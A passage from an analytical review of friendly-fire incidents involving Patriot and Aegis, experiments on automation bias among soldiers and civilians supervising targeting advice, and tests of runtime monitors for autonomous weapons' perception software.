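The Defense Science Board focused on Patriot's design and the conditions it operated in. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the coalition faced only nine missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it would meet few friendly aircraft. The encrypted IFF worked very poorly, as exercises had already shown, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found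 the resolve to fix it. Batteries also lacked a shared picture of the airspace. The panel wanted more operator control, better IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

More operator control helps only if the operator has time and information. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire based on a wrong label and a missing IFF reply. They might well have held fire if the battery had received the wider air picture. The Tornado case therefore supports the panel's advice on identification more strongly than its advice on autonomy, while the F/A-18 case gives stronger support to the advice on autonomy.

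Ding looks at an earlier stage, when contractors write the software. The Pentagon usually bought software in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, coding, testing and use. Operators saw the product near the end, when changing the basic design had become too expensive. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the Aegis software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Ding contrasts his account with two older theories, that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact quickly and in complicated ways, and that well-run organisations can avoid them. He argues that both begin their analysis too late, after the weapon has entered service.

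Ding's counterexample is the software that the US Air Force used to plan flights out of Kabul in August 2021. The unit that wrote it worked closely with its users, and when the growing number of flights overloaded the program, the unit made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding concedes that this was one mission. The software also wasn't a weapon, and no enemy was trying to deceive it, so the case shows that close contact with users speeds up repairs but doesn't show that it prevents mistaken attacks.

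One way to compare the explanations is to ask which change would most likely have prevented each accident.

| Case | Better-prepared supervisors | Less autonomy, better identification | Developers closer to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | Only if someone had told them when to restart | No, the battery failed to fire at a real missile | Probably, by revealing how long units ran the system |
| Vincennes | Perhaps, though the crew was under great stress | Doubtful, since people made the decision on accurate data | Perhaps, through clearer displays |
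| Tornado | Perhaps, if the crew had known of the misclassification | Yes, with working IFF or a wider air picture | Perhaps, through criteria fitted to Iraq's missiles |
| F-16 | Doubtful | Probably, through better identification | Unclear |
| F/A-18 | Perhaps, if the officer had kept the mode in mind | Yes, in semi-automatic mode | Doubtful, since the false tracks were hard to foresee |

No single explanation covers all five cases. Ding's is strongest for Dhahran, where the office that maintained the software did not know how soldiers used the machine, but it is incomplete even there. He argues that a better Army organisation could not have prevented the failure, yet the engineers had a correction ready five days after the Israeli data arrived. The Army still had to deliver it and warn crews clearly, and a message that gave 20 hours as the limit for continuous running might have been enough.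 Ding grants that the theory of inevitable accidents fits the F/A-18 case well.

In at least three of the five cases, somebody on the American side already knew of the weakness. The project office knew about the shifting gate, testers knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and exercises had exposed the faulty IFF. The people who could act on this knowledge either had not received it or had not acted on it. This finding should also apply to systems that learn from data, since armies will buy, test and teach them through the same kinds of organisation. The particular faults are a poorer guide to such systems, because an engineer could narrow Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile by editing a rule, whereas a trained image recogniser has no such list of criteria to edit.

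### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

The two services use similar systems, so the organisations can be roughly compared. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the systems function by function. Both can identify a track automatically, propose targets for a person to engage, or fire without human action unless someone intervenes.

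| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual mode | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Crews switch on separate automatic functions, singly or together |
| People | Two in the battery's control van | Several qualified sailors to identify a single track |
| Training | Drills, and trust in the system | Responsibility on the watch team, and warnings that equipment fails |
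| Worst known error | Two friendly aircraft, 2003 | An airliner with 290 people, 1988 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built a bias towards trusting the machine into its organisation, while the Navy built in a bias towards trusting the human, and that neither removed the risk. They also say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. This fits the British account of the Tornado incident, but it conflicts with Hawley's account if they also mean the F/A-18 incident.

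The comparison lacks error rates, since nobody has published how many tracks each system classified or how many errors each crew caught. The services also work in different conditions. A cruiser has room for a large team, while a Patriot crew sits in a van and may have lost contact with its headquarters. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so it may reflect lessons from the accident more than the training the crew received.

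The difference between the services can become small under pressure. The same manual says that IFF equipment may be faulty and that sailors should get as many aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact. If time is short, however, they must assume the contact is an enemy. A Navy crew following this rule could also have fired on the silent Tornado.

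## Experiments on people who supervise machines

The accident inquiries did not establish how often supervisors catch a machine's errors. Experimenters can measure this because they decide which outputs will be wrong and count how many the participants notice. Kahn and colleagues, in their comparison of Patriot and Aegis, distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for instance by approving an attack on a bus that software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. Recent experiments on targeting deal mainly with errors of commission.

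### Soldiers and cadets judging a machine's advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the experiments closest to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to a summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. A Carnegie Endowment account (2026) of what appears to be the same work adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that more detailed information closed this gap.

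These results count against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. They are weaker evidence about whether soldiers catch errors, because the researchers measured willingness to approve a strike. Someone who distrusts a machine will refuse more of its proposals, but may refuse right and wrong ones alike. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, therefore treats the ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones separately from the general readiness to refuse. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used it to compare two designs of decision support with 290 people online, examining both how users reached their decisions and how well they scored.

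For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured the errors of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025 they gave the cadets a task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to the public. Participants decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own side or the enemy from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They do five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft are hidden and they have 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then recommends an answer, which is right or wrong at random, and participants can change theirs.

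In the easier rounds participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI's advice there was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for 702 civilians of similar age and education. (The study also gives 3.9% and 9.0%, but those figures include rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake.)

Even the higher figures understate how persuasive the advice was, because participants who had picked the wrong answer had no correct answer to abandon. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%. If, before seeing any advice, they were right as often in the test as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer in about 11% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and civilians in about 35%. These estimates are rough, and the true shares are probably higher because the practice rounds were easier,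 with no time limit and nothing hidden.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they can't prove it. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But fewer than half of the cadets they contacted finished the survey, and the civilians had taken it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible as long as the description of the testing is honest.

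The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This is not good evidence that people ignore a machine that is right, because the count seems to include everyone who didn't switch after correct advice, and many of them must have had the right answer already.

### When people can't check the advice

The original experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), had 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right half the time, so switching was not always a mistake. The estimated chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence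 among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but have yet to learn its limits.

People who were less skilled at the task also deferred more. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their minds on an AI's advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. On average, participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 50%. Many therefore had little basis for overruling the adviser, so following it was not obviously irrational.

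In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants no way to check a robot's answers. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the robot gave its answer, participants could change theirs, and then they decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes, and its answers were random.

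When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory (135 people) and 67% online (423 people). In those rounds their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. Nobody told participants how they had scored, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was useless.

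Training probably explains only part of the large gap between these results and West Point's. Cadets could compare the aircraft with the guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory to rely on. If that difference is the main reason for the gap, a supervisor who can watch the video of a target will resist a bad recommendation much better than one who sees only a label and a score.

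Working with an adviser for months doesn't seem to make people immune to its influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then asked them to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the assistant then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 changed again. The question had no correct answer, so the study doesn't measure error detection, and some cadets may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Still, it suggests that advice can sway future officers even on questions of life and death.

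### Long watches, good records and lost practice

The targeting experiments lasted minutes and contained many errors, whereas real supervisors watch for hours, during which errors may be rare. Norman Mackworth studied how well people detect rare signals over long periods in the 1940s for the British air force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. His participants watched a pointer move round a dial in steps for two hours and reported the occasional jumps that were twice the usual length. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

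People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are not tired. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and need more evidence before they say they have found something.

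People tend to miss more of a machine's failures when it has a good record. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engines. These participants noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept changing between high and low. Participants whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures, so the others missed failures because they divided their attention between a machine they had learned to leave alone and tasks they had to do themselves.

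Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) tested students for errors of omission and commission in a simple flight simulator. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events they had to respond to, while those whose aid failed to announce the same events noticed 59%. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

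Supervisors also lose track of the situation, because following events on a screen takes less thought than directing them. Eventually they may lose the skill to do the task themselves. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. A 2025 study in Poland found that doctors performing colonoscopies without AI detected growths in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry about "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave ethical judgements to software become worse at making them.

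### Taking back control

Most research on how fast people can step in comes from studies of cars that drive themselves until they alert the driver to take over. A 2019 review of 129 such studies found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A driver can grab the wheel in that time without understanding what is happening on the road. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with 5 seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers with 7, but braked more and checked their mirrors less.

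Understanding a scene takes longer. Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2017) showed 34 people animations of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. With longer animations, people placed the other cars more accurately, up to a limit somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20. A weapons supervisor must also decide what an object is and whether it is a lawful target, so takeover times from driving are probably too short for targeting.

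A supervisor who must notice an error without a warning has a harder task than a driver who gets one, and may not respond even to an alert. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash with Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Weeks earlier, Tesla's president, who knew the product well, had tested the system and missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

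Watching several vehicles divides attention further. Researchers estimate how many vehicles one operator can handle with a measure called fan-out:

number of vehicles = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance suffers, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can go 50 seconds without attention and then needs 10, one operator can handle six drones. Better automation lengthens neglect time and so appears to allow more drones per person. In a simulation by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007), operators who redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight managed up to 12 but did worse with 16.

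However, fan-out is a poor guide to how many weapons one person can check for errors. The supervisor looks at each of the six drones once a minute. The drone in the first section's abort example needed only 20 seconds to reach its target after the first sign of trouble, so it could hit the wrong vehicle before the supervisor looked at it. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article on fighter pilots who direct accompanying drones, raises the same problem for lists of targets, where a pilot in combat might overlook one civilian aircraft that the software had wrongly tagged as an enemy.

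### What vetoes cost

A supervisor can approve wrong targets and veto correct ones, and the mistaken vetoes can turn a commander against vetoes in general. Suppose, for illustration, that software proposes 100 targets, of which 5 are wrong, and that the supervisor vetoes 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The supervisor then stops three wrong attacks and lets two go ahead, while the unit loses 4.75 correct targets. Of the 7.75 vetoes, 61% are mistaken.

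| Situation | Wrong targets proposed | Stopped | Attacked | Correct targets refused | Share of vetoes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 100 targets | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.75 | 61% |
| Supervisor becomes more reluctant to veto | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.9 | 49% |
| Software improves | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.95 | 89% |
| Half the time per target, 200 targets | 10 | 4 | 6 | 9.5 | 70% |

The supervisor in the first row cuts the share of attacks on wrong targets from 5% to about 2.2%. But a commander who judges the supervisor by results may see mostly lost opportunities. When a refused target turns out to have been a real rocket launcher, people hear about it, perhaps because the launcher goes on to fire, whereas preventing a wrong attack leaves no evidence.

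The second row shows how the supervisor might respond to that pressure. He catches only 40% of the wrong targets but refuses just 2% of the right ones. His record looks better because fewer than half of his vetoes are mistaken, but one more wrong attack goes ahead than in the first row. Better software makes the problem worse, because when only one target in 100 is wrong, nearly nine out of ten vetoes by the first-row supervisor are mistaken. A commander could reasonably question whether the supervisor is needed, and the rarity of errors also makes him less alert.

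The last row assumes that halving the time per target lets the unit process twice as many targets, and that the supervisor's catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. Wrong attacks over the same period then triple from two to six. If the catch rate stayed at 60%, they would still double to four. The size of the fall is a guess, but the direction is plausible. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which gave participants less time and hid more of the aircraft, participants changed their answers on an adviser's advice about 3 percentage points more often.

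A commander can treat each veto as a request for a second look, so that the 4.75 correct targets are delayed instead of lost. That works for a building or a parked vehicle, but a moving launcher may be gone before anyone checks it again.

### Which remedies have measurable effects

Planted errors have worked well in training. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) taught people to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that specific training on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission.

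Planting errors during real work could help supervisors catch errors they would otherwise rarely see. Airport scanners already insert fictional weapons into images of real bags, and Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses. The bursts also made people readier to report a target, and a similar shift in a targeting supervisor would mean rejecting more of the machine's correct targets. An airport can tell a screener after a miss that the weapon was not real, but an army that planted a false target among real ones would need a completely dependable way to stop the attack if the supervisor approved it.

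Showing people how confident a machine is helps in some settings. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a flight simulator an aid that advised them about ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's changing confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust an AI's predictions, but didn't make their joint decisions more accurate. A confidence display is also only as accurate as the machine's estimate of its own reliability, and image recognisers can be very confident about images unlike their training data.

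The evidence for explanations is discouraging, although they are popular with regulators. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, explanations reduced aversion to the system in the Israeli experiments. Lower aversion helps if soldiers are refusing good proposals, but it could also make them approve more bad ones.

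The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independently the two reviewers judge. If each independently catches 60% of wrong targets and either can veto an attack, together they catch 84%. In the starting case, wrong attacks would fall from two to 0.8, but refused correct targets would rise from 4.75 to 9.3. Independence is hard to achieve. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that a faulty aid misled two-person crews as often as people working alone. Both members of a crew see the same display, and each may rely on the other to check. A second reviewer who uses a different source of data and doesn't know the first one's verdict should do better.

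Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. It argues that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little after about 7. It bases these numbers partly on Lu and colleagues' traffic experiment, in which estimates of speed were still improving after 20 seconds. The group calls 5 seconds a conservative minimum that guarantees nothing. Its proposal would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which probably include Patriot, whose crews had very little time in 2003.

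How people use the delay matters more than its length. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had people planning healthy meals either wait for an AI's advice, ask for it, or decide for themselves first. All three designs reduced overreliance, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures for decisions about killing. However, the West Point cadets committed to an answer before seeing any advice, as did Holbrook and colleagues' participants, who still usually changed their answer when the advice disagreed. Deciding first is probably not enough when people have no way to check the advice. A system that shows its recommendation from the start may produce more automation bias than these experiments found.

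### Compared with people working alone

Defenders of targeting software object that unaided people also make many mistakes, and the experiments support this. Before any advice, Holbrook and colleagues' participants were wrong 28% to 35% of the time, and the cadets missed 23% of practice rounds even with clear pictures and no time limit. A machine that was wrong in 5% of cases would make fewer errors than any of these groups. Deferring to the robot did harm in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments because its advice was random. If it had been right 95% of the time, the people who deferred most readily would have scored best.

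Adding a human supervisor can worsen a good machine's results. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the people alone when they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Experiments should compare people alone, the machine alone and the two together, on the same targets and with the same information. Armed forces rarely publish such figures. The comparison should include the number of attacks as well as the error rate. Suppose analysts working alone choose 100 targets and get 8 wrong, while supervised software processes 1,000 proposals and attacks wrong targets at the starting case's rate of 2 per 100. The software's error rate is a quarter of the analysts', but 20 wrong attacks go ahead instead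 of 8. American forces reportedly used such software to strike thousands of targets in Iran within a short time. A software fault can also recur in every similar case until somebody finds it, whereas analysts tend to make different mistakes.

### From volunteers to crews in combat

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public by arguing that nothing suggested ordinary people would identify aircraft differently from the junior personnel who do this job. The West Point results weaken that defence, because cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians. Online samples therefore probably exaggerate how easily a bad recommendation misleads trained people who can check it.

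Other features of the experiments make supervisors look better than they would be at work. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and half of the advice was wrong. A crew near the end of a night shift, with a system that has been right for weeks, works in conditions closer to those of Mackworth's and Parasuraman's experiments, where detection dropped. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare, so training doesn't remove this effect.

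The effect of danger is harder to predict. *The Development of Overtrust* had participants decide whether to trust a robot with the life of a fictional cat, and it concedes that people might choose differently for a real pet. Having real lives at stake could make a supervisor more careful, as the Israeli soldiers were when collateral damage was high. Fear of an incoming missile could make a supervisor less careful, because waiting might kill the crew.

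The Israeli and West Point results are the best guide to deliberate strikes planned at a desk, and they suggest that military personnel do not simply obey the machine. The older work on attention and takeover is more relevant to air defence and to one person watching many drones, and its results are much less encouraging. None of these experiments measured how often experienced crews catch rare errors over a full shift, so the 60% in the veto calculation could be far too high or too low for any real unit.

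## Engineering tests of automatic error detection

Runtime monitors, programs that check a weapon while it operates, can examine every image and every second of a flight, which people on a long watch can't do reliably. Monitors that check an aircraft's position and movement have worked well, and one has saved pilots' lives since 2014. In several recent tests, however, monitors that check object-recognition software missed most of its errors.

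### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

The simplest monitor checks the weapon's position, the time since activation and the number of attacks so far against limits that a person set before launch. It permits an attack only if all three are within those limits. It doesn't have to recognise anything, so fog and camouflage don't affect it.

Such limits reduce the harm from errors but do not detect them. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone's recognition software has failed completely and picks vehicles at random in a place where one in five is civilian. If the drone may attack ten times, it hits two civilian vehicles on average. A limit of one attack reduces that average to 0.2, but an army that launches ten such drones will again hit two. A limit on area can do more, provided the commander knows that the area contains no civilians and that none will enter it.

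The monitor also depends on accurate position data. Jammers can block satellite navigation signals and other transmitters can imitate them, so a drone's computer may place it inside its permitted area when it is several kilometres outside.

### A simple controller that can take over

Many flight-control programs are too complex for engineers to prove safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a workaround called the simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, normally flies the aircraft. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to breach a safety limit, and if it is, a switch transfers control to a simple backup controller. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup.

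The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works on this principle. It monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path, and when it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Popular Science describes two of the cases, about six months apart, in which F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada and the software took over.

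The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths. The rescues are better evidence than the 98% figure, which is an estimate of what the system could do. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It is a transparent program that supervises a human, whereas a monitor on an autonomous weapon would have to supervise a neural network.

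Singletary and colleagues built a monitor that takes control gradually. It repeats three steps throughout the flight:

1. It simulates the backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's present state.
2. It finds how close the simulated path comes to any limit, and checks that the path ends in a condition the aircraft can safely hold.
3. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is 0 when the margin is large and rises towards 1 as the margin disappears.

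Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 m and loses 400 m of height while pulling out of a dive. At 1,500 m the margin is 800 m and the pilot has full control. At 750 m the margin is 50 m, so most control has passed to the backup.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School helped test the monitor on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The monitor kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, area and g-force every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, at 95% confidence. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the mathematical proof, which holds only if the model of the aircraft is accurate.

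Engineers can also combine several monitors. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines a neural-network flight controller with one monitor for limits such as speed and angle of attack, another for collisions and boundaries, and a safety pilot as backup to both. The collision monitor needs tighter thresholds than the other monitor and the pilot, so that it acts first.

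These methods could keep an armed drone out of a village or prevent it from hitting its own launcher. They depend on a formula for the distance to danger, and nobody has such a formula for the distance between a correct target and a wrong one.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

To monitor target recognition, engineers often measure how much an image differs from the training data. An out-of-distribution detector computes a familiarity score from the image or from the network's internal values for it. If the score falls below a threshold, the detector reports the image as unfamiliar.

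A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more familiar ones. To compare detectors, researchers often set each detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) formally defines this measure.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports this measure for ten established detectors on ordinary photographs. The detectors wrongly accepted between 17% and 74% of the images in one of the easier unfamiliar sets, and between 74% and 92% of images that closely resembled the familiar classes. A good result on one set was also a poor guide to results on another. One detector accepted only 11% of unfamiliar textures but 80% of the look-alikes. The look-alikes matter most for a weapon,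 because a civilian lorry may differ very little from an army one.

In *RS-OOD*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider existing methods and benchmarks poorly suited to images taken from above, partly because data are scarce and the scenes contain objects at many scales. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) adds that the usual scores can't show whether software has missed an unfamiliar object entirely. If a drone's software doesn't detect a civilian standing beside a tank, the monitor has no label to check.

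A network can also learn the wrong thing from familiar images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) shows this with radar images. On a standard set of ten types of military vehicle, a network identified 99% correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and repeated the training and the test. The network still identified 73% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, because the ground around the vehicles revealed their type.

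On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network scored 97% on held-out images from the places where it had trained and 23% on images from new places. Its score in the new places rose to 31% when Shaya showed it only the vehicles, so the background had caused some of its errors. An army that tested the network only in the places where it had trained would have missed the drop in accuracy. A network first trained on a large collection of radar images relied even more on the background.

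Accuracy also fell when the radar's downward angle differed from those in the training data. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Shaya didn't build a monitor from this result, but one would be easy to build because the aircraft's instruments measure the angle. A program could withhold classifications when the training data has no images from a similar angle.

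Filling only some of the gaps in such a library can worsen recognition of the vehicle types that still lack images. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised 22% of vehicles when no type had training images from the test angle. When most types had such images, it recognised only 9% of vehicles of the remaining types, and mislabelled most images of them as one of the types that had been added. An army that hurriedly added new images of enemy vehicles, but none of civilian ones, might therefore cause its system to label more civilian vehicles as military.

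Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, try to train networks to reject unknown vehicles. Their 25 networks learn to respond strongly to ten target types and weakly to three others. If the average response to a vehicle is weak, the system rejects it as unknown. The test includes types the networks have never seen. Flynn and colleagues set the threshold where the rate of correct rejections exceeds the rate of mistaken ones by the widest margin. This treats rejecting a real target and accepting a civilian vehicle as equally bad, which is a moral and military choice as well as a statistical one.

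### Calibrated confidence and conformal prediction

Recognition software usually gives a confidence score with each label, and a monitor can block attacks when the score is low. The scores are well calibrated if labels with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction goes further and produces a list of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. A simplified example for 90% works as follows:

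1. Engineers collect 99 labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. For each image, they record how much confidence the network gave to the correct label.
3. They rank these values from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 30%.
4. For each new image, the monitor lists every label with a confidence of at least 30%.

If the network gives a new image 55% for tank, 35% for lorry and 10% for bus, the list contains tank and lorry. A weapon that may attack only when the list contains just one label, and that label is military, would hold fire.

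The guarantee is an average over all images. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances. If the lists omit the correct label for every ambulance and for 50 other vehicles, 90% of the lists still contain the correct label. The failures can also cluster in the lists that permit an attack. If 400 of the 1,000 lists contain only one label and all 100 failures are among them, a quarter of those single labels are wrong.

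According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the guarantee also requires the new images to come from the same source as the 99. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested the guarantee on medical images. It held for familiar data but failed when the images came from a new setting, and also when only the mix of classes changed. A weapon would face both changes whenever a front moved from farmland into a town. According to *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the lists omit the correct label too often when difficult conditions are more common than they were in the calibration data. In war, smoke and dust could make such conditions more common.

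In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) adjust the threshold using unlabelled images from the new setting. This recovers some of the lost reliability but makes the lists longer. For a weapon, longer lists mean more refusals, which is safer as long as commanders don't lose patience and switch the monitor off.

### Comparing several models or sensors

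A monitor can also compare the labels that several recognition models give to the same object, and then drop or flag those that conflict. The best tests for this purpose use simulated drone images of a city. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) trained one model in clear weather and five others in one kind of bad weather each, then tested all six in mixtures of weather conditions. In clear weather, the clear-weather model found 62% of the objects, and 75% of its detections were right. In the worst mixture, those figures fell to 14% and 16%.

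Ngu and colleagues then applied error-detection rules from the training data to each model separately. One rule was that pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap. The table shows results from the worst mixture as approximate numbers per 1,000 real objects.

| Model trained in | Correct detections before rules | Wrong before | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 140 | 735 | 130 | 111 |
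| Snow | 260 | 331 | 250 | 282 |
| Fog | 250 | 375 | 250 | 375 |

The rules removed about 85% of the clear-weather model's wrong detections with little downside, but only 15% of the snow model's and none of the fog model's. They also can't recover objects that a model missed. With the clear-weather model, about 870 of every 1,000 objects remained undetected, which is dangerous if a weapon relies on the same software to check for bystanders.

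Combining the models helps with the missed objects. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) looked for the largest set of detections with few contradictions between models. Across 15 weather mixtures, this improved the F1 score by about 13.6% over the best single model. The F1 score combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of objects found).

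A follow-up by Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, found that a simple vote did as well as abductive fusion when there was no attacker. Both methods averaged an F1 of about 0.64, against 0.55 for the best single model, and both fell to 0.34 in one of the hardest mixtures. The follow-up also tested a learned error detector, which judged each detection by its distance from typical training examples. 74% of the detections it flagged were wrong, but it found only 19% of the errors.

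These results leave out detections of objects that don't exist. Before combining the models, Leiva and colleagues used the correct answers to remove detections that matched no real object. A drone in combat has no list of correct answers, so the test provides little evidence about errors like the false missile track that led a Patriot to fire in 2003.

The same study paired a model trained on colour images with one trained on infrared. Their outputs almost never conflicted, and combining them worked no better than the infrared model alone. Both models had learned from paired images of the same scenes, and in the test both received the same picture, whether colour or infrared. A colour camera and an infrared camera pointed at the same vehicle could do better, because a hot engine shows up in infrared even when paint hides the vehicle's outline.

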